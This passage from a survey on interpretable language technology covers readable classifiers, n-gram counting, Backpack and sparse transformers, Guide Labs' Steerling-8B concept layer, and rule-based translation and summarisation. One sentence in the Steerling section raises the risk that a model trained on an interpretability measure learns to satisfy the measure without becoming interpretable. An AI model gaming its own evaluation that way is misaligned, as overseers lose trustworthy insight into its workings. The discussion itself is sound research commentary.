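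Even so, each reading is at least a claim someone can check. An applicant can check "no regular income" against a bank statement without knowing anything about neural networks, whereas an LLM's overall verdict of "not eligible" offers nothing so specific to dispute. This advantage depends on who has a reason to check. Someone wrongly refused a benefit will probably look for the mistake, but someone wrongly granted one probably won't, so an agency would also have to check a random sample of files itself.

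The reply is much weaker for vague concepts, since people may disagree about whether an article is "fact-checkable". It fails altogether when a score leaks, because the label can be correct while the decision depends on something else. A developer who wants people to check the readings should therefore use a few factual yes-or-no questions and pass nothing else from the network to the decision. A benefit office can often do this because the law supplies the questions. For the bank requests, no one had a good enough list of concepts.

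## Language models built to be interpretable

A benefit decision has two possible outcomes, but a model that writes text chooses each token from its whole vocabulary. Steerling-8B, a recent model designed to be interpretable, has a vocabulary of 100,281 tokens. A 200-token answer takes 200 choices among about 100,000 options, and the choices affect one another.

Readable classifiers don't extend to open-ended writing. The Chalmers group's spoken/written classifier has 4.47 million features. To choose among 100,281 tokens, it would need about 448 billion weights, one for each pairing of feature and token, and it still couldn't track an argument across paragraphs. DAISY avoids this problem by using prewritten sentences, but these don't work for open-ended writing either. The models that write best are neural networks with far too many parameters for anyone to follow.

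### Predicting words by counting

The oldest language models are readable because they only count. To estimate how likely "penicillin" is after "allergic reaction to", an n-gram model looks up both phrases in its corpus:

P(penicillin | allergic reaction to) = count("allergic reaction to penicillin") / count("allergic reaction to")

If the shorter phrase occurs 40 times and "penicillin" follows it in 10 of them, the probability is 10/40 = 0.25. Readers can check this figure by reading the 40 passages.

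A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 3 × 10²³ five-word sequences, and no corpus contains more than a tiny fraction of the sensible ones. Developers therefore rarely used sequences longer than five words, so their models usually predicted each word from no more than the four before it.

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) removed the limit on n-gram length and counted n-grams in a corpus of 5 trillion tokens. The software sorts every position in the corpus by the text that follows it, which puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, so it can count them by finding the first and the last. To predict the next token, the model starts with all the preceding text and drops the earliest words until the rest occurs somewhere in the corpus. It predicted the next token of human-written text correctly 47% of the time, compared with 29% for a five-gram model. Neural models also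 made better predictions when Liu and colleagues combined their probabilities with those from Infini-gram.

However, a long context often occurs only once in the data, and the model gives the token that followed it a probability of 1. The model also can't use similarities in meaning, so a thousand passages about amoxicillin don't help it predict text about penicillin. Liu and colleagues found that in open-ended writing it could pick irrelevant tokens and make the text digress. The method has been more useful for searching text. OLMoTrace, a 2025 tool, finds passages in a language model's training data that match its output word for word. The matches show which text the model could have learned from, but not what caused the output.

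### Making parts of the network readable

Backpack models, which John Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2023, keep a neural network but make its last step a sum over word senses. Every word in the vocabulary has 16 sense vectors, each of which raises the scores of some next words and lowers others. A transformer, the type of network behind most LLMs, processes the text and computes a weight for each sense of each word. The score of a candidate word y is

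score(y) = Σ αⱼₗ (sⱼₗ · wᵧ)

where sⱼₗ is sense l of the word at position j, αⱼₗ is its weight, and wᵧ holds the output weights for y. The sense vectors are the same in every context, so an editor who changes one changes it everywhere. For occupations such as "nurse", one sense mostly raised the scores of stereotypically gendered pronouns, and turning it down reduced the bias.

A Backpack with 170 million parameters predicted text about as well as an ordinary model with 124 million. But the transformer that computes the weights is still a black box. The senses also have no names, so a reader has to guess what each one means from the words it makes more likely.

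OpenAI researchers tried to simplify the transformer in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They forced most of its weights to zero during training, leaving as few as one in a thousand, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. They then removed every part of the model that wasn't needed for a given task, repeating this for a set of simple Python tasks. One task was to end quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit that remained for this task, one neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies the kind of mark to the end of the text.

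These circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same prediction error. But a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of equal ability, and the researchers couldn't yet keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Barbiero and colleagues point out that sparsity restricts how a model computes but not what its parts mean, so someone still has to work out what each neuron does.

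### How Steerling-8B works

The company Guide Labs released Steerling-8B in February 2026, and its announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), calls it the first inherently interpretable language model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail et al., 2026) describes the model in full. It has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens.

Most LLMs write from left to right, but Steerling fills in blanks. It starts with a block of 64 masked positions, fills in the one where its prediction is most confident, and repeats until the block is complete. For each position, the calculation runs as follows:

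1. A transformer turns the text into a hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers.
2. A small network gives each of 33,732 known concepts an activation between 0 and 1. A second does the same for 101,196 unknown concepts, which have no labels during training. The model keeps only the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest unknown ones.
3. Each concept has its own embedding. The model multiplies the embeddings by the activations and adds them up, which gives a known part k and an unknown part u.
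4. Whatever these two parts miss becomes the residual, ε = h − k − u.
5. The output layer computes a score for every token from the sum k + u + ε.

The output layer only multiplies and adds, so each concept makes an exact contribution to a token's score:

contribution = activation × (concept embedding · output weights of the token)

If the concept "Mediterranean cuisine" has an activation of 0.8, and multiplying its embedding by the output weights for "olive" gives 2.5, the concept adds 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.0 to the score of "olive". If all the known concepts together add 3, the unknown ones 4 and the residual 1, the score is 8. The model then converts the scores of all the tokens into probabilities.

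Steerling can also estimate which words of the prompt mattered, by measuring how the output changes as each word's embedding moves from the mask to the real word. The mask is a better starting point than a string of zeros, because the model has learned to treat it as missing information. But the model is trained only on masks and real words, never on the blends in between. A third tool retrieves training passages that resemble the output. Madsen and colleagues state that it measures similarity and doesn't show that those passages influenced the output.

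### Where the concept labels come from

No existing list of concepts was broad enough to label a trillion tokens, so Guide Labs built one with an LLM. The LLM tagged 44 million short passages, which produced 14 million different tags. Software grouped the tags by meaning and discarded incoherent groups. The LLM named the remaining groups, and further rounds merged near-duplicates. Guide Labs then trained a smaller model to assign these concepts and used it to label the whole training corpus.

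These labels are rough. On new passages, an LLM judge rated the relevance of the assigned concepts at 2.94 out of 5 on average, where 3 means "moderately present". The judge was the same LLM that wrote the tags and names, but people who rated samples from the process gave slightly higher scores.

A label also applies to a whole passage, typically about 150 tokens, without marking the words that express the concept. Training therefore combines the activations kₜ of a concept across the passage's masked tokens:

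P(concept occurs) = 1 − Π(1 − kₜ)

With three masked tokens and activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the result is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. The model can match a label by activating the concept anywhere in the passage, so the label gives little reason to trust the activation at any particular word.

Guide Labs also tested the names on people. Nine participants saw lists of words typical of 100 concepts and wrote their own names for them. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases and none in 17%. Eight participants then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing their source. The LLM's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for other participants' names. This is decent evidence that the names suit the training passages, but the participants weren't judging what the trained model's activations represent.

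### Benchmark results

| Model | Training compute (Steerling = 1) | Average of seven benchmarks | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 46.4 | 44.4 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 2 | 48.2 | 45.9 | 13.1 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 2 | 49.3 | 48.2 | 17.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 2 | 61.8 | 65.9 | 70.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4 | 67.3 | 63.7 | 67.5 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 5 | 60.4 | 64.3 | 46.4 |
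| LLaMA3 8B | 16 | 60.0 | 65.4 | 48.7 |

The compute figures are from Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a short summary of the paper. Steerling's average score is about 6 points below that of the other six models, all released between 2023 and early 2025. Madsen and colleagues emphasise that Steerling beats models with comparable compute budgets, but it beats LLaMA2 and DeepSeek only because of GSM8K. On the other six benchmarks, LLaMA2 averages 54.0, DeepSeek 54.6 and Steerling 52.9. Steerling's GSM8K score was 14.0 before a final 150 billion tokens of training with more mathematics and code.

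LLaDA is the closest match to Steerling because it also fills in masked tokens and used only about twice the compute. LLaDA has no concept layer and scores 10 points higher, but the concept layer may not be the reason because the two models were trained on different data. Madsen and colleagues also blame some of Steerling's weaknesses on a training schedule that masked too much of the text, which lowered its MMLU score by about a quarter from its peak before they corrected the schedule.

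On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, Steerling solved 8.5% of the problems. A version trained to follow instructions averaged 33.6 on a different set of six benchmarks, compared with 37.4 for DeepSeek and 54.7 for LLaDA. Steerling shows that a model with a concept layer can write fluent text at this size, but it is far less capable than current LLMs.

### Does interpretability improve with scale?

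The developers' most ambitious claim is that larger models of this kind become easier to understand. To test it, Madsen and colleagues trained many smaller models, both left-to-right and mask-filling, with and without the concept layer. They used four measures of interpretability:

- how well the activations match the concept labels
- how little the known and unknown parts overlap
- what share of the output scores comes from concepts rather than the residual
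- how well the tokens that each concept favours fit its name, as rated by an LLM from 1 to 5

All four improved with more compute in both kinds of model. The paper describes its experiments as covering three orders of magnitude of compute, but the planned budgets for the smaller models with concepts run from 10¹⁹ to about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, a 31-fold range. Steerling is a single data point far outside that range, at about 250 times the largest of these budgets.

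Steerling's results were close to most of the forecasts based on the smaller models. The share from concepts was 0.876 against a forecast of 0.915, and the rating of the names was 3.77 against 3.87. The overlap between the known and unknown parts was 1.55, which was better than the 2.16 forecast from compute alone. But it was worse than the 0.62 given by a second forecast, which treated model size and amount of data separately and fitted the smaller models better.

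More training didn't always help, either. The rating of the names peaked near 4 in the first third of Steerling's main training run and ended at 3.73. The overlap fell after the final 150 billion tokens, then rose to 2.86 when the model learned to follow instructions. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), an earlier post about smaller models, reported that concept detection accuracy stayed flat as models grew.

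All these measures concern the concept layer. They don't show that the transformer beneath it becomes easier to follow, and a larger transformer has more calculations to follow.

The evidence on the concept layer's overhead is more encouraging. The layer makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model but only 4% in Steerling. Guide Labs describes the loss in performance as a small constant gap, but the fitted curves aren't parallel. The models with concepts improve faster, which Madsen and colleagues attribute to the concept list overloading the smallest ones. The experiments therefore don't establish that the gap is constant, but they give no evidence that it grows.

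### What the exact contributions explain

The residual is whatever remains after subtracting the two concept parts from h, so adding all three gives h again. When Steerling is in use, its output layer therefore receives the same numbers as it would without the concept layer. The exact sum isn't evidence that the concepts matter, because any number can be split this way. For example, someone could pick 3 and 4 at random and write 8 as 3 + 4 + 1.

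The evidence has to come from how the model behaves without the residual. During training, the developers randomly removed the residual, which pushed the model to use the concepts. Guide Labs reports that removing it from the finished model only slightly affected results on several benchmarks. This is good evidence that the known and unknown concepts together provide most of what those tasks need. The design that Ismail and colleagues described in 2025 had no residual. Madsen and colleagues restored it after a smaller model scored about 0.31 on HellaSwag without a residual and 0.36 with one.

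The share of 0.876 is weaker evidence than it seems. It counts known and unknown concepts together, so it doesn't show how much of a score comes from concepts with names. In the "olive" example, the share is 7/8, or 0.875, although the named concepts supply only 3 of the 8 points. The measure also ignores plus and minus signs. If the known concepts added 5, the unknown ones subtracted 5 and the residual added 1, the share would be 10/11, or 0.91, even though the first two cancel out and leave only the residual.

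An unknown concept gets a name only if someone studies it after training, much as researchers do with the features of a sparse autoencoder. Steerling therefore still depends on post-hoc explanation for the part of the score that comes from unknown concepts.

Known concepts can suffer from leakage. In an example from Madsen and colleagues, a concept labelled "sports" also encodes gender, so its contribution to the score would be exact but misleading. To discourage leakage, the developers often replaced the predicted activations with the true labels during the main training run. They phased this out over the final 150 billion tokens and didn't use it during instruction training, so the model had less protection against leakage in the later stages of training.

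A model trained on a measure of its own interpretability may learn to satisfy the measure without becoming more interpretable. Steerling's design partly addresses this problem. Its concepts are on the path to the output, so changing one activation while holding everything else fixed changes the scores by exactly the predicted amount. However, the names given to the concepts can still be wrong.

The transformer that produces the activations is also opaque. If Steerling named the wrong drug, a user might see that "antibiotics" contributed heavily, but not why that concept was active. Madsen and colleagues define inherent interpretability narrowly enough to allow this. They promise reliable answers to particular questions about an output, not an understanding of the entire model. In its summary, Guide Labs also calls Steerling "not a fully transparent model". Suvanto's definition of a glass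 box requires inspectable mechanisms and readable inputs. Only Steerling's last step comes close to meeting it, and only where the concepts have accurate names.

### Outside tests

Barbiero and colleagues tested how many known concepts Steerling's predictions depend on. They applied their violation formula while adding concepts in order of activation. The violation fell below 0.1 with about 500 concepts, or 1.5% of the known ones. This is far better than the scores above 0.8 they found for chains of thought.

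The two results aren't directly comparable, because the researchers left Steerling's unknown concepts out of the calculation. The test therefore shows that a small fraction of the known concepts accounts for nearly all of the known concepts' contribution, but not how large that contribution is. The figure of 500 is also much higher than the 32 known concepts the finished model should use at one position, perhaps because the test ran without that limit.

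A person could hardly study 500 concepts for every word, so Barbiero and colleagues also tried keeping only the 16 most active. The predictions then depended on exactly those 16 but became worse, and Barbiero and colleagues don't recommend the setting for practical use. Their test is the best outside evidence on Steerling, though it isn't entirely independent, since Madsen and colleagues thank Barbiero for feedback on their paper.

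### Steering the model

If the concepts work as their labels suggest, a user should be able to strengthen one and get more text about it. Madsen and colleagues tried this with 72 concepts. An LLM scored each passage from 0 to 2 on how strongly it expressed the concept and on how well it was written.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined (harmonic mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing the concept in the prompt, before the final training | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
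| Steering, before the final training | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering, after the final training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

At first, about a third of the concepts, mainly rarer ones, never became active, however strongly the researchers steered the model towards them. The model had not been exposed to this kind of steering in training. Steering improved after the researchers added short training phases that taught the model to respond to concepts at particular words. Even then, the combined score was no better than the one the earlier model had achieved with a plain description in the prompt, because steering expressed the concepts more strongly but made the writing worse.

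Steering adds the concept's embedding to the hidden states in earlier layers rather than using the exact sum. The remaining transformer layers then process it in ways nobody can predict from the concept's contribution. Hewitt (2026) shows in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a single steering vector in an ordinary language model could produce four different behaviours at four different strengths. Steerling's training may make its concepts more consistent, but users would have to check this at each strength they want to use.

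Barbiero and colleagues compared a small imitation of Steerling with other designs, all trained on simple stories with 623 concepts. Changing a concept affected the next word less in the imitation than in any of the other three interpretable models. But when they suppressed a group of concepts, the probability of the related words fell almost to zero, so steering away from a topic worked well.

Their own design trains the readable part separately, so the residual can't influence what that part learns. A user can then switch the residual off and get text that comes only from named concepts. The model predicted text better than the other interpretable models with the residual on, but its perplexity was more than ten times that of an ordinary model with the residual off. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Even for simple stories, the named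 concepts left out most of what the model needed to choose the next word.

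## The research agenda and how far it has got

Steerling keeps a neural network and makes its last step readable. Other researchers want to do without the network, or at least keep it out of decisions. Several have published conflicting lists of proposed next steps.

### What each programme asks for

Rudin and five colleagues set out ten challenges for interpretable models in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021). Many concern other kinds of data, but four bear directly on text:

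- case-based reasoning, in which a model decides by comparing an input with known examples
- supervised disentanglement, which gives each named concept its own place in a neural network
- unsupervised disentanglement, which separates concepts that nobody has named in advance
- describing the "Rashomon set", meaning all the models that are nearly as accurate as the best one

Results have since appeared on the first three. ProtoLens is a form of case-based reasoning. The Text Bottleneck Model and Steerling's known concepts are attempts at supervised disentanglement, though leakage shows that the disentanglement is far from complete. Steerling's unknown concepts and the 2026 studies of neurons fall under unsupervised disentanglement. The Rashomon set matters because Rudin expects a large set of good models to include a readable one. Describing that set is much harder for a text classifier with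 millions of features than for a form with ten boxes.

In *The five Is*, Wahde and Virgolin want to know which readable operations a dialogue agent needs before a person can teach it complex procedures, and how to limit the damage when a black box misinterprets a user's request. They would also like agents to learn some of their programs from data. The usual way of training neural networks doesn't work here, because it adjusts numbers in small steps and an if-then choice can't be adjusted that way. They suggest program synthesis, an automated search for a program that reproduces a set of examples.

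Such a search can find the wrong program. If the only example came from a database of Paris, Marseille and Lyon, sorting the cities in either direction would put Marseille second, so both programs would fit the example. A person could spot the mistake in the finished program, or add an example with four cities.

DAISY has since produced results on the operations and on teaching by conversation, but its programs still come from a teacher rather than from data.

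Suvanto wants to improve text classifiers by collecting features from many subject areas, which would help where labelled text is scarce. Another proposal is to build a dictionary of synonyms from a neural network's similarity scores. If "dreadful" never occurred in training, the classifier could look it up and use the weight for "terrible". People would have to check the dictionary, because neural networks often give opposites such as "hot" and "cold" high similarity scores. Suvanto also proposes trials on clinical notes, to help prevent self-harm, and in schools, where a student accused of handing in AI-written work could see the reasons.

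Other groups have results close to the dictionary idea. Gao and colleagues used language models to supply Tsetlin machines with groups of related words, as did *Clusters are All You Need*. Suvanto's own classifier has been tested on film reviews and radio transcripts, but not on clinical notes.

Leonelli wants a tested interface between an LLM that reads documents and a Bayesian network that reasons about them. If the LLM keeps missing the language that signals criminal intent, the estimates may be reversed, so that intent seems more likely in the files that don't mention it. If the LLM's first reading also determines which variables the network uses, a missed fact could remove the variable that would have revealed the omission, so Leonelli would always include the main legal conditions. Nobody has yet worked out when the system should stop sending questions back to the LLM.

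*Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) gives code for a simpler interface. The LLM fills in fields, each with a closed list of permitted values. If a value isn't on the list, the program rejects the request and names the field. The decision rules read only valid fields. This check keeps out malformed readings but not false ones, because "unemployed" is a permitted value whether or not the applicant has a job. The interface also doesn't supply the likelihood ratios that Leonelli's network needs.

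In *Black Box AI?*, Nirenburg argues for agents that understand what they read. People leave much of their meaning unstated, so an agent needs explicit knowledge of language and of the world to recover it. Nirenburg says agents can learn this knowledge as they work, in reply to the usual objection that nobody could write it all down. The talk's summary calls the method "proven" but gives no measurements. LLMs now recover a great deal of unstated meaning, so the argument is more persuasive about explaining decisions than about understanding language.

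### Replace the network, confine it or redesign it

Rudin wants to replace black boxes in high-stakes decisions, and Nirenburg wants to build language agents on entirely different foundations. Leonelli thinks many fields can no longer do without LLMs, but would use them only to handle the language.

Rudin and Leonelli disagree partly because they use different examples. Rudin's best examples start from a form that already lists a person's age and past convictions, while Leonelli's starts from a folder of letters and bank statements. If a caseworker reads the folder and fills in a form, a small readable model can do the rest. Whether a person or an LLM should do the reading then depends on how many files there are and how often each reader makes mistakes.

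Wahde and Virgolin also confine neural networks to the edges of a system, but give them a smaller task. Their black box interprets a single request, which the user can clarify, whereas Leonelli's LLM has to extract every relevant fact from documents whose author may not be available to correct it.

Guide Labs redesigns the network itself, as do Rudin and colleagues in their challenges on disentanglement. Unlike a rule system, a redesigned network can write about anything, but most of its calculation stays opaque.

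Toy (2024), in *Transparency in AI*, prefers to leave the network unchanged and build a separate, transparent system that approximates its decisions. Toy values the flexibility of a pure neural network and thinks that separating explanation from operation resembles human cognition. This supposed resemblance is a doubtful recommendation, because people often sincerely give reasons that had little to do with their decisions. Rudin's objection to surrogate models also applies here.

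### How a rule-based translator works

Translation is the task in which the "replace" camp has its most surprising results. Apertium is free, open-source software for building translators from dictionaries and rules. Kulik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Precision over Scale*, used it to translate Polish into Silesian, a regional language that about 467,000 people in Poland speak at home. Given the Polish for "Your father worries too much", *Twój ojciec za bardzo się martwi*, an Apertium translator works roughly as follows:

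1. Analysis: a dictionary lists the possible readings of each word. *Martwi* can mean "worries" or "the dead".
2. Tagging: a part-of-speech tagger picks one reading from the context.
3. Lexical transfer: a bilingual dictionary supplies translations, such as *fater* for *ojciec* ("father").
4. Lexical selection: if a word has several translations, the program chooses one.
5. Structural transfer: rules change the word order, make words agree, and add or remove words.
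6. Generation: another dictionary supplies the correct form of each word.

Kulik and colleagues' translator rendered an ambiguous word as "the dead", which ruined the sentence. A developer can trace the error to that choice and write a rule to fix it, such as one that selects the verb reading directly after *się*. The system already has 31,757 word pairs and 2,349 rules. Its developers haven't estimated how many ambiguous words remain or how long it would take to deal with them.

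Translating between related languages takes fewer rules. Frontull and Moser (2024), in *Rule-Based, Neural and LLM Back-Translation*, built a program that translates into Italian from a variety of Ladin, a language with about 30,000 speakers in the Dolomites. They converted a published dictionary into 742 patterns of inflection, which cover 19,034 words, and added only 13 transfer rules. One of these rules deletes *pa*, a word that emphasises a question in Ladin and has no Italian equivalent. When a word has several readings, the program takes the first one listed, regardless of context, so they added translations of 900 common phrases to prevent some of the resulting mistakes.

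A person can follow one translation through these steps but couldn't hold the whole system in mind. The tagger is the least readable part of the Silesian system because it is a hidden Markov model.

### Rules against neural translation

The usual score for translation is BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human translation. A good translation in different words can score badly, so BLEU is useful for comparing systems on the same test but not for comparing scores from different tests.

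*Findings of the WMT 2024 Shared Task Translation into Low-Resource Languages* (Sánchez-Martínez, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2024) compared Apertium with entries from 17 teams on three minority languages of Spain. The table combines its results with those for Silesian and Ladin.

| Translation and test | Apertium (BLEU) | Best neural system (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Polish to Silesian, BOUQuET | 36.7 | 26.3 |
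| Polish to Silesian, stories | 10.3 | 8.0 |
| Polish to Silesian, FLORES | 14.9 | 17.7 |
| Spanish to Aragonese | 61.1 | 63.2 |
| Spanish to Aranese | 28.8 | 30.4 |
| Spanish to Asturian | 17.0 | 23.2 |
| Ladin to Italian, a foundation's statute | 11.4 | 26.8 |
| Ladin to Italian, *Pinocchio* | 8.5 | 16.4 |

Rule-based translation has had its clearest success with Silesian. Kulik and colleagues built both the winning translator and the collection of stories, but the translator's lead was largest on the BOUQuET sentences, which came from elsewhere. The best neural system on BOUQuET was a small model they had trained on about 22,800 carefully prepared sentence pairs. Google Translate scored 21.8 and GPT-5.4 scored 20.0. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so the lead may already be smaller.

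Google's translation mistakes show why data matters. According to Kulik and colleagues, many occur because it translates through English, whose verbs usually don't show who is acting. For example, it turned "And I'll bring the kids" into a sentence about other people bringing them by car. Google did win on FLORES, possibly because its training data included those sentences, which have been public for years.

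The Aragonese result makes Apertium look better than it is, because experts produced the correct translations by editing Apertium's drafts and changed only about a quarter of the text. The Aranese translations also began as Apertium drafts, but from Catalan, and the experts changed far more of them. The gap was widest for Asturian, where the translations didn't start from Apertium. The winning Asturian entry gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 LLM, the 20 most similar translated sentences as examples.

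Neural translation of these languages has continued to develop. *Teaching a Multilingual Translation Model Regional Varieties* (2026) compares several neural systems and finds that SalamandraTA-7B performs best in almost all cases.

Rule-based translation does worse than neural translation on Esperanto, even though the language was designed to have a regular grammar. *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (de Gibert and de Gibert, 2026) compared systems using chrF++, a score that counts matching sequences of letters as well as matching words. The rule-based system Apertium scored 47.0 from Esperanto into English, against 67.3 for the best neural model, and 50.8 against 60.0 in the other direction. There is plenty of data for this pair of languages, some 70 million sentence pairs before cleaning. Rules seem to compete best where two languages are closely related and there is little good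 translated text to learn from, however regular the grammar is.

Twelve of the 17 teams in the Spanish comparison also used Apertium's translations to create or select training data for their neural systems. One team fell back on Apertium when its neural model produced a suspiciously long or short translation. Another, the company imaxin, added new rules and dictionary entries to Apertium, which raised its Asturian score from 17.0 to 17.6. For Aragonese and Aranese, people commonly edit machine drafts instead of translating from scratch. *Do Rule-Based Tools Help LLMs Translate Endangered Uralic Languages in the Prompt* (2026) examines giving rule-based tools to an LLM.

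### Summaries made of copied sentences

An extractive summariser selects sentences from a document and copies them. A simple, fully readable version counts how often each word occurs, ignoring very common words such as "the". It adds up the counts for the words in each sentence, divides by the number of words counted, and keeps the sentences with the highest averages. Suppose a hospital letter reads:

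"The scan showed a small mass. It is probably harmless. A second scan in June will check whether the mass has grown."

"Scan" and "mass" occur twice and the other counted words once.

| Sentence | Sum of counts | Words counted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scan showed a small mass. | 6 | 4 | 1.50 |
| It is probably harmless. | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| A second scan in June will check whether the mass has grown. | 8 | 6 | 1.33 |

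A two-sentence summary would leave out "It is probably harmless." It would copy the other two sentences accurately, and anyone could repeat the arithmetic, but the summary would make a reassuring letter sound frightening to the patient.

Transparent summarisation of this kind classifies each sentence as "keep" or "drop". It can't invent a fact, which is an advantage over an LLM, but it can mislead by omission. It also can't combine points from different pages or explain a medical term in plainer words. A pronoun may become unclear if the sentence before it is dropped, as in "It is probably harmless".

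Copying sentences from a document doesn't make their selection transparent. If a neural network scores the sentences, a reader can check that each selected one appears in the document but can't see why it scored highly. The same is true of the rationales that neural classifiers extract.

### Answering open questions

DAISY depends on stored facts and taught steps, but an open question may be about anything, and few of the relevant facts are in structured records. A transparent system can instead search documents and return the passage that matches best. BM25, a widely used ranking formula, adds up a score for each word that the question and the passage share, giving more weight to rare words, so anyone can see which words put a passage at the top.

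A patient might ask, "Can I have coffee before my operation?" The hospital's leaflet says, "Drink only water after midnight if your surgery is in the morning." The two share no important words, so BM25 would probably miss the sentence. A dictionary of synonyms could link "operation" to "surgery", but the system would still have to infer that "only water" rules out coffee, and the answer depends on the time. Nirenburg wants agents to have this kind of unstated knowledge.

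Many current systems search for passages and then have an LLM write an answer from them, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. The patient would probably get a correct answer with a link to the leaflet. Leonelli objects that the LLM still reasons in its own unstructured way, with no formal check that its conclusion follows from the passages. A link lets the patient check the answer but doesn't prove that the LLM relied on the leaflet. Checking may be enough for a simple question, but it is much less useful when an answer draws on 30 documents, because the patient would have to read them all.

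### Where each task stands

The table shows results for readable or partly readable systems alongside those of a neural system, except in fact extraction, where the comparison is with TEES, an older machine-learning system. A dash means the two kinds of system do such different jobs that a single score wouldn't compare them fairly.

| Task | Transparent method | Result against rival | High-stakes setting? |
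|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews | Weighted words and phrases | 92.5% against 96.5% | No |
| Telling speech from writing | Weighted words and phrases | 95.3% against 97.3% | No |
| Finding allergies in hospital records | Tsetlin machine | F1 69.3% against 67.2% | Experiment on hospital records |
| Tagging parts of speech | Brill's learned rules | 96.6% against 97.85% | No |
| Extracting protein events | Reach's hand-written rules | Precision 92.9% against 83.9%, recall 56.0% against 83.5% | Cancer research, not treatment |
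| Judging entailment | SLITE, partly readable | 85.9% against 88.7% | No |
| Answering a driver's requests | DAISY | Precision 92.3% against 68.3%, recall 32.1% against 57.6% | Only students playing doctors, in a separate study |
| Translating Polish into Silesian (BOUQuET) | Apertium | BLEU 36.7 against 26.3 | No |
| Translating Spanish into Asturian | Apertium | BLEU 17.0 against 23.2 | No |
| Summarising | Copying sentences | – | – |
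| Answering open questions | Database steps or word search | – | – |

The gaps are smallest where single words and short phrases carry most of the information, while Reach and DAISY fall behind on recall. The favourable result on hospital records is within the margin of error, and the comparison was with a small network from 2018.

None of these tests involved decisions about real patients, defendants or applicants, although such decisions are the main reason researchers give for building transparent systems. Suvanto's proposed trial on clinical notes would come much closer. But hospitals can't publish their notes for other researchers to check, a problem that doesn't arise with film reviews.
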